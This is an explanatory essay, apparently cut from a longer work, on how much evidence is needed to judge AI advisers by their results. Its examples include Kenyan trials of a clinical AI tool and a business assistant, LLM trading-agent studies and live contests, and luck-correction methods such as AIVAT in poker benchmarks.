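The reductions in rated errors, 13% for treatment and 16% for diagnosis, were statistically significant, but the difference in how patients felt was not (p = 0.234). Korom and colleagues state that the study was not powered to detect an effect of that size. Only about 39% of patients answered the call, and the published confidence intervals imply roughly 4,500 answers per group. With that many answers, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the tool prevented more than a quarter of poor recoveries, lowering the rate from 4.3% to about 3.1%. At the same response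 rate, Penda would need more than 60,000 visits per group to get 24,000 answers in each.

Over 95% of patients felt better within eight days whether or not the clinician had the tool, so most of the errors it prevented could not have changed whether a patient reported feeling better by then. The physicians' ratings measure the errors directly, so far fewer ratings than patient reports are needed to average out luck.

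The ratings have weaknesses. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was only fair, with kappa values (a measure of agreement beyond chance) between 0.22 and 0.29. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes than those without it, with medians of about 600 and 490 characters, and a physician who sees only the record may mistake fuller notes for better care. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

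Patients' reports can mislead too. Patients who physicians judged had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those judged to have received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge care partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. If so, a company that scored the tool by how many patients came back satisfied could reward it for unnecessary prescriptions. Averaging over more patients would reduce the effect of luck on that score but would not remove this bias.

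Penda also recorded what AI Consult would have shown clinicians who did not have it, so Korom and colleagues could look only at visits with at least one red signal, which marks a serious concern. In those visits the reduction in diagnostic errors was 31.5%, about twice the overall figure. Leaving out visits where the tool had little to add makes its effect less diluted, but the comparison is no longer fully random. Clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red signals, so their remaining red-signal visits may have differed from those in the other group.

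### The follow-up trial

A second trial in the same network followed patients much more closely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published it in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers and lost touch with only about 1% of the patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned escalation to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Experts who did not know which clinicians had the AI tool decided whether each case counted as a treatment failure.

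Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't. However, the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the group without the tool and only 90 to the group with it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. This corresponds to an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

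The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a reduction from 2% to 1.5%, close to the trial's estimate, would take about 10,800 patients per group by the formula for two success rates, or about 16,000 with the trial's allowance for similar results among patients of the same clinician. The trial had fewer than 5,000 per group. Its result makes a large benefit unlikely but is compatible with a modest one or none, so it doesn't prove that the tool fails to help patients.

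Experts' ratings again showed a clearer benefit with fewer cases. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed for quality, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts from the tool mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. If partly following an alert gives half its benefit, the alerts achieved a little under half their potential benefit. A study would then need more than four times as many patients to detect the tool's effect as it would if clinicians fully followed every alert.

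Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Her account is compatible with the trial's result, which could not distinguish the average benefit from luck. Five fewer failures per 1,000 patients would mean one patient spared in every 200, so several clinicians could tell such a story.

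Luck is even harder to average out for hospital admissions and deaths. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 14 were admitted or died, compared with 17 among the rest. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

### An AI business assistant for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Profits vary far more between businesses than recovery does between patients with minor illnesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business assistant through WhatsApp. The others received business training guides, which people rarely read. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food joints.

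With one measurement from each of 320 entrepreneurs per group, the formula for continuous results gives a detectable difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Otis and colleagues improved on this by combining weekly and monthly profits and revenues into one index, surveying everyone four times after the assistant became available, and adjusting for earlier performance. The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, which implies a standard error of about 0.056. The trial therefore had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16. Without the improvements, detecting an effect that small would have taken roughly twice as many entrepreneurs.

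An effect of 0.16 standard deviations is large in money terms. Otis and colleagues report in their online appendix that monthly profits in the control group averaged 25,699 Kenyan shillings during the trial, with a standard deviation of 27,924. An effect of that size would therefore be about 4,500 shillings a month, or 17% of average profit. If the assistant had raised profits by 10%, the trial would have had only about a 37% chance of detecting the increase.

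In the February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues compare their result with earlier studies in which AI assistance improved performance on workplace tasks by about half a standard deviation. The trial's confidence interval excludes an average improvement that large in business performance, but includes the smaller gains typical of training by people.

The average also combined opposite effects. Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to compare entrepreneurs who performed above and below the median before the trial. Those below it did 0.09 standard deviations worse with the assistant, and those above it did 0.19 better. The smaller effect is better established, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to −0.03, while the interval for the larger one runs from −0.02 to 0.38. Small businesses' profits vary less in absolute terms, so the trial could detect a change of about 0.09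 in the weaker group, but a change in the stronger group had to be about 0.29 to be detected. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker group and a possible gain of over 15% for the stronger.

About 88% of the entrepreneurs with access to the assistant asked it at least one question, so low use does not explain the small average effect. Non-use at that rate would raise the number of entrepreneurs needed by only about 30%. How they used the answers probably mattered more. Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the weaker ones more often cut prices or advertised, while the stronger ones picked suggestions that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts. Profits therefore reflect both the assistant's advice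 and the entrepreneur's judgment in choosing from it, and no number of results would separate the two without a record of who followed which suggestion.

### What one user can learn

Few people will bring 30 lawsuits, but someone who asks an AI adviser when to buy plane tickets or which shares to sell may collect a few dozen results. If 21 of 30 recommendations turn out well, the adviser's true success rate could plausibly be from 52% to 83%. The success rate also doesn't show how much the adviser helped, because the user might have done just as well alone.

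To find out whether the adviser does better than their own judgment, the user could toss a coin each time to decide which to follow. With 15 results each way, they could reliably detect only a difference in success rates of about 50 percentage points or more. With 20 each way, they could usually distinguish success rates of 80% and 40%, but the difference between two competent advisers is likely to be much smaller.

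A user who only needs to pick an adviser can settle for weaker evidence. If two advisers cost the same and the user knows nothing else about them, the one with more successes is the best bet, even when the difference is far from statistically significant. After 15 results each, an adviser with a 70% success rate will be ahead of one with a 50% rate about 83% of the time, behind about 9% of the time, and otherwise tied. If the rates are 55% and 50%, the better adviser will be ahead only about 54% of the time and behind about 32%. Choosing wrongly matters little in that case, since the worse adviser leads to only one more failure in every 20 decisions, on average.

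## Why a long track record can still mislead

These sample sizes apply only if the results are independent and complete, the evaluator picked the adviser before seeing any of them, and every important kind of result happens often enough to turn up. Otherwise, a long record can contain much less information than its length suggests, and collecting more results may not help.

### One court ruling, 100 cases

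Suppose 100 users go to trial while a higher court is considering a point of law that affects them all. Its ruling is equally likely to raise every user's chance of winning to about 93% or to lower it to about 67%. Each user still has an 80% chance before the ruling, so the recommendation is as good as it was. But if one user loses, the ruling probably lowered everyone's chance, so the others are more likely to lose too. The ruling moves each chance by about 12.6 percentage points, which accounts for a variance of 0.126², or about 0.016. That is a tenth of the total variance of 0.16, so the correlation between any two results is 0.1.

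The variances of independent results simply add up. With a correlation of ρ, each pair of results also adds 2ρ times the variance of one result, and *n* results form *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. This makes the variance of the total 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large. Dividing by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

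For 100 results with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9. The standard error of the success rate is 13 percentage points instead of 4. A thousand such results are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 10, because they all reflect the effects of one ruling. Spreading the original 100 cases evenly over ten unrelated points of law would raise the effective sample size to about 53. Comparing two advisers is easier if the ruling affects both sets of users equally, since much of the shared luck then cancels out.

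### Disasters too rare to appear

Suppose an AI adviser recommends an investment that earns 1,000 more than a safe one in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 5 million in the other. On average, users who follow this advice lose about 4,000. Yet the chance that 300 independent cases pass without a loss is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The evaluator then sees 300 identical gains, and a standard error calculated from them would be zero.

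A record of 300 cases without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If half of all such advisers carry the hidden risk and half carry none, that record raises the probability that the adviser is safe from 50% to only 57%. It takes about 3,000 clean cases to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the investment loses money on average at any risk above about 1 in 5,000, and ruling that out takes about 15,000 clean cases.

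Rare successes can have the opposite effect, making a good adviser look poor until one arrives. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores AI models partly by how much they would earn from bets on real events, reports wide confidence intervals for average returns. The models earn little or nothing on most events and occasionally make a very large gain.

### The best of 20 advisers

Suppose 20 advisers have no skill, and each makes 100 calls at even odds, such as whether a share will beat the market next week. Each adviser's expected success rate is 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent rates is typically about 1.9 standard errors above average, so the best adviser is typically right about 59% of the time. Any one adviser has less than a 3% chance of reaching 60%, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of the 20 will. On the next 100 calls, the adviser with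 the best record will be right about 50% of the time.

Picking the adviser with the best record can still be sensible, but it is a mistake to expect that record to continue, or to test it as if the user had chosen the adviser before seeing the results.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, uses a formula from finance for how good the best of *N* unskilled candidates will look:

excess of the best over the average = s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

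Here *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. *z(q)* is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability *q*. With an *s* of 5 points, the formula gives a score of about 59% for the best of 20 advisers, 63% for the best of 100 and 66% for the best of 1,000. An evaluator who doesn't know how many advisers someone tried can't tell whether 63% is impressive.

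### Results that never reach the evaluator

A track record can be missing results because users ignored the advice. Suppose an adviser tells everyone to go to trial, although half of its users have an 80% chance of winning and the other half only 40%. If the users with weak cases recognize this and settle, only strong cases reach court, and the adviser's record shows a win rate of 80%. If everyone had followed the advice, the rate would have been 60%, and half of the users would have followed poor advice.

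Some users follow the advice and never report back. If 600 of 1,000 users do well, and half of those report it but only a fifth of the disappointed users do, the AI company hears about 300 successes and 80 failures. It would calculate a success rate of 79%, although the true rate is 60%. With a million users and the same reporting rates, it would get the same wrong figure with a much smaller standard error.

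Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same user without the advice. In the first Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the success rate was above 95% for patients whose clinicians had the tool and almost as high for patients whose clinicians didn't. A company that knew only the first figure could have advertised it.

### AI agents in three stock markets

All of these problems affect AI trading agents, which are programs that ask a language model what to buy and sell. Trading advice is unusually hard to judge by results, because competing investors quickly remove easy gains and the differences between agents are small compared with the effects of luck. Good and poor legal advice may be easier to tell apart. But share prices are public, so researchers can calculate what other trades would have earned on the same days, while nobody can calculate the outcome of a trial that never took place.

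*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models from four companies as trading agents, in 91 runs across three periods of the US stock market: a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000, chose among 56 large companies after every fifth trading day, and paid realistic trading costs. It saw headlines only after publication. In most runs, Wang replaced company names and dates with codes to make the period harder for the model to recognize.

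| Period | S&P 500 fund | Models' average returns | Average share held in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

The table covers the runs with hidden names. All six models did better than the market in 2022, but that year's results alone don't establish that they were skilled. An agent that keeps half its money in cash will lose about half as much as a falling market, whichever shares it picks.

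Two runs of the same model in the same period with different random seeds had returns that differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The seed decides which codes replace the company names, and models also vary their answers from run to run. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. If returns follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. Six equally good models, each run once, would end about 11.7 points apart from best to worst. Wang averaged several runs for three of the models, which reduces the effect of luck, but a gap of 8.7 points is still about what luck alone might produce.

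Running more seeds would reduce the luck that comes from the seed, but not the luck that comes from the market. All 91 runs came from 18 combinations of model and period, so Wang treated the combinations, rather than the runs, as the independent units when calculating a confidence interval for the average. Even 18 may overstate the number of independent results, because there were only three markets, and in each one the six models traded the same shares on the same days.

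### Separating skill from exposure

To find out how much of the return came from holding the market, Wang broke down each run's daily returns:

return above Treasury bills = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + unexplained part

The market factor is the return of the S&P 500 fund above Treasury bills. The other factors are the extra returns of small companies, the growth-heavy Nasdaq 100 and recent winners. Each β, or exposure, measures how strongly the agent's returns moved with that factor. Alpha (α) is the average return left over, which should reflect any skill at picking shares.

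In the median run, exposure made up 78% of the return, with each part measured by its absolute size. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence against skill. The typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so an agent's alpha would have had to be about 14% a year to be statistically significant. With that much noise, detecting a real alpha of 2% a year with 80% power would take about a century of returns.

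The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so agents of this kind are unlikely to have a useful alpha on average. These agents had only public prices, indicators and headlines, and no tools or long-term memory, so the result may not apply to an agent with better information.

Wang also reports that a simple trend-following rule returned +19.0% in 2026 and +67.4% in 2020, more than any model's average in either period. It was the best of five textbook rules both times, and the other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026. Someone choosing a rule in advance might easily have picked one of those four, so the comparison is partly another case of picking the winner after the results are known.

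### Random shares from the same sector

A year of returns is one draw from one market, but the runs also contained 9,101 separate decisions to buy or sell. Wang compared each with what chance would have produced on the same day:

1. Record how the chosen share did against the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days, counting a sale as good if the share then did worse than the fund.
2. Replace it with a random share from the same sector, keeping the day and the choice to buy or sell.
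3. Do this for every decision in the run and calculate the average result, then repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.
4. Find the percentage of these random versions that the agent beat.

Suppose an agent buys shares in a chip maker, and they beat the S&P 500 fund by 3 percentage points over the next five days. If randomly chosen technology shares bought that day beat the fund by 3.5 points on average, the agent gained from the sector and not from its choice of company. Comparing shares from the same sector bought on the same day removes the luck they had in common.

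An agent without skill would beat half of its random versions on average, and Wang's agents beat 54%. Seven runs beat more than 95% of their random versions, and six beat fewer than 5%. By chance, we would expect between four and five of the 91 runs in each group. A company that published only the top seven could present each as a skilled trader.

The comparison also guards against a flaw in the list of shares. Wang chose companies that are large today, which leaves out those that have shrunk since 2020. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have earned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund. Twenty trading days after a decision, the shares that agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the fund on average, but the shares they had sold were also 0.94% ahead, so the first figure alone doesn't show skill. Random replacements come from the same list, so they share this advantage.

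This test doesn't measure whether the agents chose good sectors or held more shares at the right time. When Wang swapped whole portfolios instead of single decisions, the agents beat 48% of random portfolios from the same sectors and 55% of those from any sector, so their choice of sectors may have helped a little. Their timing in 2020 was poor. They held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

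### Published trading studies

Many studies of trading agents report better results than Wang's, but few provide the information needed to judge them. Xu, Wang and colleagues checked 18 of these studies for six kinds of evidence in their November 2026 review, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. None fully documented when information became available, what the models might remember, how the researchers chose the assets, trading costs, or how the researchers chose which version of the agent to report. The sixth kind was results across different market periods, which four studies reported adequately according to the review's text and six according to its table. Xu and colleagues graded reporting rather than correctness, and chose the studies to cover a range of designs, so these counts don't show how common the problems are or how much they inflate returns.

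One of the 18 studies, FinMem, chose its agent's attitude to risk by seeing which setting earned the most in the test period. It also repeated its runs and ran a significance test, but neither step corrects for choosing the setting that way. Xu and colleagues explain how quickly the options multiply. Four prompts and three memory settings give 12 versions of an agent, and five runs of each give 60 results. A researcher who reports the version with the best average has picked from 12 candidates, while one who reports the best single run has picked from 60.

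In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited a larger collection of 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. The median test lasted 12 months, and half of the papers deducted no trading costs. Only 9% corrected their results for the number of versions tried. Another 23 reported a count, but 13 of those counts were of repeated runs of one version. Language models coded the papers, with a second pass on 18 of them. Zhang sells research tools in this field but has released the data for others to check.

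Gencay built a system that automatically recorded each of up to 100 strategies proposed by a language model and compared the best with the performance that luck would produce. It also tested strategies on later data that the search had not used. No strategy from GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 passed the full evaluation, but simply holding the market did.

Gencay also points out that failing such a test doesn't prove a strategy is worthless. Finance researchers often use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs (2.8 ÷ 0.5)², or about 31, years of data for an 80% chance of a significant result, before any correction for the number of strategies tried.

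### Live contests

Public contests rank AI models by what they earn in real time. In *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), HKU Business School gave ten models $100,000 each to trade currencies, precious metals and a stock index on live data for six weeks. Alibaba's Qwen came first with a return of 9.9%, and DeepSeek came last with a loss of 15.1%.

If six-week returns had a standard deviation of about 8 points, the best and worst of ten equally skilled traders would finish 25 points apart on average. The models could borrow to enlarge their positions, so a standard deviation of that size is plausible. HKU Business School warns that six weeks are only a snapshot. The ranking doesn't fully match the school's earlier tests of reasoning, and the school infers that static tests can't fully measure what models can do. That may be true, but a ranking produced mostly by luck would not match those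 tests either.

An earlier contest, the first season of Alpha Arena, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Qwen finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek came second with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. DeepSeek went from second of six in that contest to last of ten in the later one, although the two contests used different model versions and different markets. Qwen won both, but if all ten models in the later contest were equally skilled, the earlier winner would still have had a one in ten chance of winning again.

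Midway through that season, Qwen and DeepSeek had each more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated traders who bought and sold at random with similar borrowing, and about 10% of the simulations did as well as the leader. If each random trader has a 10% chance of doing that well, at least one of six independent random traders would do so about 47% of the time. By the end, four of the six models had lost money, and Ross found that none had done better than random trading. The organizer, Nof1, had warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that "early successes may be the result of luck".

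A Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes a later set of Alpha Arena contests, in which eight models each traded US technology shares in four two-week rounds. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. The article also cites a count of 11 trading arenas. At least one model made money in every arena, but the median model made money in only two. Anyone who reads only about the winners will get a much better impression of AI traders than the full results support.

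The public results are probably incomplete, and may leave out the best agents as well as many of the worst. Arenas tend to be short-lived, perhaps because most models lose money. The article quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, who expects people with a successful AI strategy to keep quiet about it.

### What live results are worth

Organizers of live contests can reply that their results have one major advantage, because no model can have memorized a price that doesn't exist yet. In Wang's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna was given only company names and dates from 2022, and in 75% of cases it correctly identified whether the shares had risen or fallen over a 20-day period. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. A model tested on 2022 prices could therefore appear to forecast price movements that it had memorized.

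Corrections for luck do not catch a strategy that uses future prices. Gencay deliberately gave one strategy access to them, and its Sharpe ratio of 35 passed every test for a lucky search. The tests worked as intended, because the strategy's results came from the future prices rather than luck. Live trading rules out this kind of error, as long as the organizers record each decision before the result is known.

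Memory doesn't always improve a model's trading. In Wang's study, showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real company names did not improve its forecasts. Across models, runs with real names earned 1.3 points more on average, but mainly because they held more of the market. This may not hold for every model and task, so it is still useful to keep models from relying on memory.

That protection shortens the record. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) argue that static tests lack the changing conditions and uncertainty of real decisions, so they tested models on live markets. But their test lasted 50 days, and a model released later can't be tested live on those same days. An organizer could run several copies of each model side by side to measure how much its choices vary by chance, but all the copies would face the same market. As Xu and colleagues put it, extra runs "do not create independent market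 histories".

Profits can also be unrealistic when the prices are live. *LiveTradeBench* simulated its trades and left out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested how much such choices matter by running 12 trading methods, five of them based on language models, in the same artificial markets. When Xue replaced instant trades at the closing price with delayed and sometimes incomplete ones, about 91% of pairs of methods kept their order in calm markets, but only about 60% did in volatile ones. Both estimates are uncertain because each run had just 12 decisions. Contests with real money, such as Alpha Arena, avoid the problem of unrealistic simulated trades.

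Replaying a period after a model's training ended gives similar protection against the model remembering what happened, provided the company states the training cutoff correctly. Researchers can also repeat the test as often as they like. Three of Wang's six models finished training before 2026, and their average returns that year were between −0.6% and +7.2%, below the market's 12.1%. Memory is therefore an unlikely source of those returns, but they cover only one market period.

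Forecasting contests can collect results faster because a model can answer many questions about unrelated events. Even so, *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a live contest for AI forecasters, estimates that distinguishing agents with small simulated edges from the market's consensus would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions. It projects that ranking agents this finely would take several years, though about 200 rounds, which the contest could complete in one year, might be enough to detect somewhat larger differences.

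## Correcting results for luck that can be measured

Collecting more results takes time, and it does not remove luck that every user shares, such as a court ruling or a falling market. Sometimes an evaluator can measure part of the luck and subtract it. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate. The evaluator must know its average to tell good luck from bad.

### Planting advice and rainfall

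Suppose an AI adviser tells farmers which maize to plant and when to sow it. One farmer follows the advice in a season with 380 mm of rain and earns 700 per hectare. Another follows it in a season with 640 mm and earns 1,300. Weather records give an average of 500 mm, and earlier harvests suggest that each extra millimetre adds about 4 to the profit. The evaluator corrects the first farmer's result as follows:

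1. Measure the chance event, which is 380 mm of rain.
2. Compare it with its average. The season was 120 mm short.
3. Work out what the difference was worth. At 4 per millimetre, the dry weather cost the farmer 480.
4. Remove that effect from the result, which gives a corrected profit of 700 + 480 = 1,180.

The second farmer had 140 mm more than average, worth 560, so the corrected profit is 740. Allowing for the weather, the farmer who earned less did better. In symbols, the correction is

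corrected result = v − c × (w − ω)

Here *v* is the profit, *w* the rainfall, ω the average rainfall and *c* the value of a millimetre of rain. Over many seasons *w* − ω averages zero, so subtracting a fixed multiple of it leaves the average profit unchanged. If half of all seasons brought 400 mm and half 600 mm, the evaluator would add 400 to the profit after each dry season and subtract 400 after each wet one. The corrected average is therefore unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low in the long run.

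The correction does change how much the results vary. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the standard formula:

variance of corrected result = Var(v) + c² × Var(w) − 2c × Cov(v, w)

The covariance, Cov(*v*, *w*), measures how far profit and rainfall move together. The variance is smallest when *c* is Cov(*v*, *w*) ÷ Var(*w*), which reduces it to 1 − r² times its original size, where *r* is the correlation between the result and the chance event. Suppose profits have a standard deviation of 500 and rainfall one of 100 mm. Rain then contributes 4 × 100 = 400 to the standard deviation of profits, so *r* is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. The correction cuts the variance to 36% of the original and the standard deviation to 300, so the evaluator needs only 36% as many results for the same precision.

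The correction helps little when the correlation is weak. With an *r* of 0.5, the evaluator still needs 75% as many results as without the correction, compared with about 10% for an *r* of 0.95. If the evaluator set *c* to 8 per millimetre instead of 4, the corrected profits would vary as much as the original ones, and with any higher value they would vary more.

Correcting for luck helps much more when many users share it. If 200 farmers in one district follow the advice in the same year, they all get the same rain, and the standard error of their average profit is about 400. Correcting for rain lowers it to 300 ÷ √200, or about 21, if the rest of their luck is independent and the figure of 4 per mm of rain is right. If the true figure is 3, a season 120 mm short of rain leaves an error of 120 in every corrected profit, and only more seasons will average that out.

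### The Claudico match

Researchers have developed this method furthest in poker, where the rules fix the probability of every card. In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading human specialists. Ganzfried (2015), who helped create Claudico, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the humans won by 732,713 chips. The big blind, a forced bet, was 100 chips, so Claudico lost an average of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Ganzfried adds that the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level.

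Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) note in *AIVAT* that professionals consider a margin of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands huge. In a similar game that they simulated, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. With that standard deviation, the standard error after 80,000 hands is about 4.6 big blinds per 100, so the margin is only about two standard errors.

### Corrections for cards and for random choices

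Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT, which starts from a rough estimate of how much each situation in the game is worth to a player. They obtained their estimates by having a program play against itself.

Suppose the next card has a one in four chance of completing the program's hand. The estimate values the hand at 12 big blinds if the card comes and at 0 if it doesn't, an average of 3. If the card comes, AIVAT subtracts the 9 big blinds of good luck from the program's result. If it doesn't, AIVAT adds 3. The average correction is ¼ × (−9) + ¾ × 3 = 0.

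This average is zero even if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the completed hand is really worth only 8. AIVAT then removes too much after good cards and adds too much after bad ones, but these errors cancel because the average of 3 came from the same estimates. Poor estimates therefore leave more luck in the results without favouring either player. Burch and colleagues point out that players also can't raise their corrected scores by changing their play to suit the method.

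Good poker players also choose some of their actions at random, because opponents could exploit a predictable player. If the program bets with a certain hand 30% of the time and checks (passes without betting) 70% of the time, its choice each time is partly luck. Suppose betting has an estimated value of 5 and checking 2. The average is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9, so AIVAT subtracts 2.1 from the result when the program bets and adds 0.9 when it checks, and these corrections also average zero. The result still reflects the program's skill in choosing to bet 30% of the time, because the average of 2.9 depends on that choice.

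AIVAT also replaces the result of the actual hand with an average over all the hands the program might have held, giving more weight to those it would probably have bet the same way. It can do this because the opponent could not see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were.

Burch and colleagues tested these corrections on a million hands that a program played against itself. The last column follows from the square of the standard deviation.

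| Corrections | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 chips | 100% |
| Cards | 21.3 chips | 67% |
| Cards and other possible hands | 16.1 chips | 38% |
| Full AIVAT, including the program's random choices | 8.1 chips | 10% |

The full method reduced the variance by slightly more than a factor of 10, as much as a control variate with a correlation of 0.95 would. More accurate estimates reduce it further. In a miniature version of poker, where the estimates were almost perfect, the standard deviation fell from 3.5 chips to less than 0.01.

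*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports the same effect in a real match, in which the program DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. DeepStack's average win was 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands before correction, with a margin of error of 22, and 48.6 after correction, with a margin of 4. The average hardly changed, but without the correction the evaluators would have needed about 30 times as many hands to get the same precision. The correction let Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, establish statistically significant wins over 10 of the 11 professionals who completed 3,000 hands each.

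AIVAT does not correct for a human opponent's choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them. But researchers can still use corrected results to pay human players. For *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues hired the professional Dong Kim to play 7,500 hands against their program. They offered him about a dollar a hand, adjusted up or down according to his corrected score. This follows Holmstrom's principle that pay should take account of any signal that helps separate effort from luck. As a side effect, Kim did not know exactly how well he was doing.

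### Language models at the poker table

Researchers now use the same corrections to compare language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had various models each play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program stronger than human professionals. The benchmark corrects for luck using GTO Wizard AI's known strategy, so it doesn't need the models' own probabilities. The table shows how it corrected three models' results, in big blinds per 100 hands.

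| | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won or lost | −26.3 | +29.1 | +20.9 |
| Averaged over the opponent's possible hands | −26.0 | +5.5 | +5.6 |
| Luck with cards | −11.4 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
| Luck with the opponent's choices | +1.4 | +13.8 | +18.8 |
| Corrected result | −16.0 | −17.8 | −20.4 |
| Standard error | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

The corrected result is the second row minus the two rows of luck. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained chips overall, so someone who looked only at the chips would have concluded that they could beat one of the world's best poker programs. After correction, both clearly lost. GPT-5.3 lost chips but has the best corrected result, though its lead over the other two is well within the standard errors.

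Later models have done better. Li, Wang and Huang (2026) report in *PokerSkill* that GPT-5.5 had a corrected loss of 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, which fell to 5.7 when they gave it rules written by poker experts.

The two papers disagree about how much the correction reduces the number of hands needed. Provost and colleagues claim a factor of ten, as Burch and colleagues did, while Li and colleagues put it at about thirty for the same benchmark. The higher figure is plausible because it matches the DeepStack results. If it is right, 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as about 150,000 uncorrected ones. Li and colleagues estimate that playing 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each version of a model.

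### Poor value estimates, and estimates chosen too late

Kim and Sandholm found two ways value estimates can do harm. They used 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played at a six-player table with human professionals. Before correction, Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After correction with AIVAT, it won 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. The corrected result was the evidence that Pluribus could beat professionals.

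Kim and Sandholm then chose new value estimates after seeing the hands, to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, now appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings in poker are another's losses. By tuning the estimates for each player separately, Kim and Sandholm could also make it appear, with overwhelming statistical significance, that every player had won or that every player had lost.

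These results are consistent with the proof that AIVAT is unbiased, because the corrections average zero over all the cards that could be dealt, but not over the cards that were. Someone who has seen those cards can choose estimates that push the result in either direction. Kim and Sandholm therefore advise evaluators to fix the estimates before seeing the data, and they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule. The evaluator of the planting advice should likewise decide beforehand whether to correct for rain, frost or hail, so that they can't try all three and keep the correction that makes the adviser look best.

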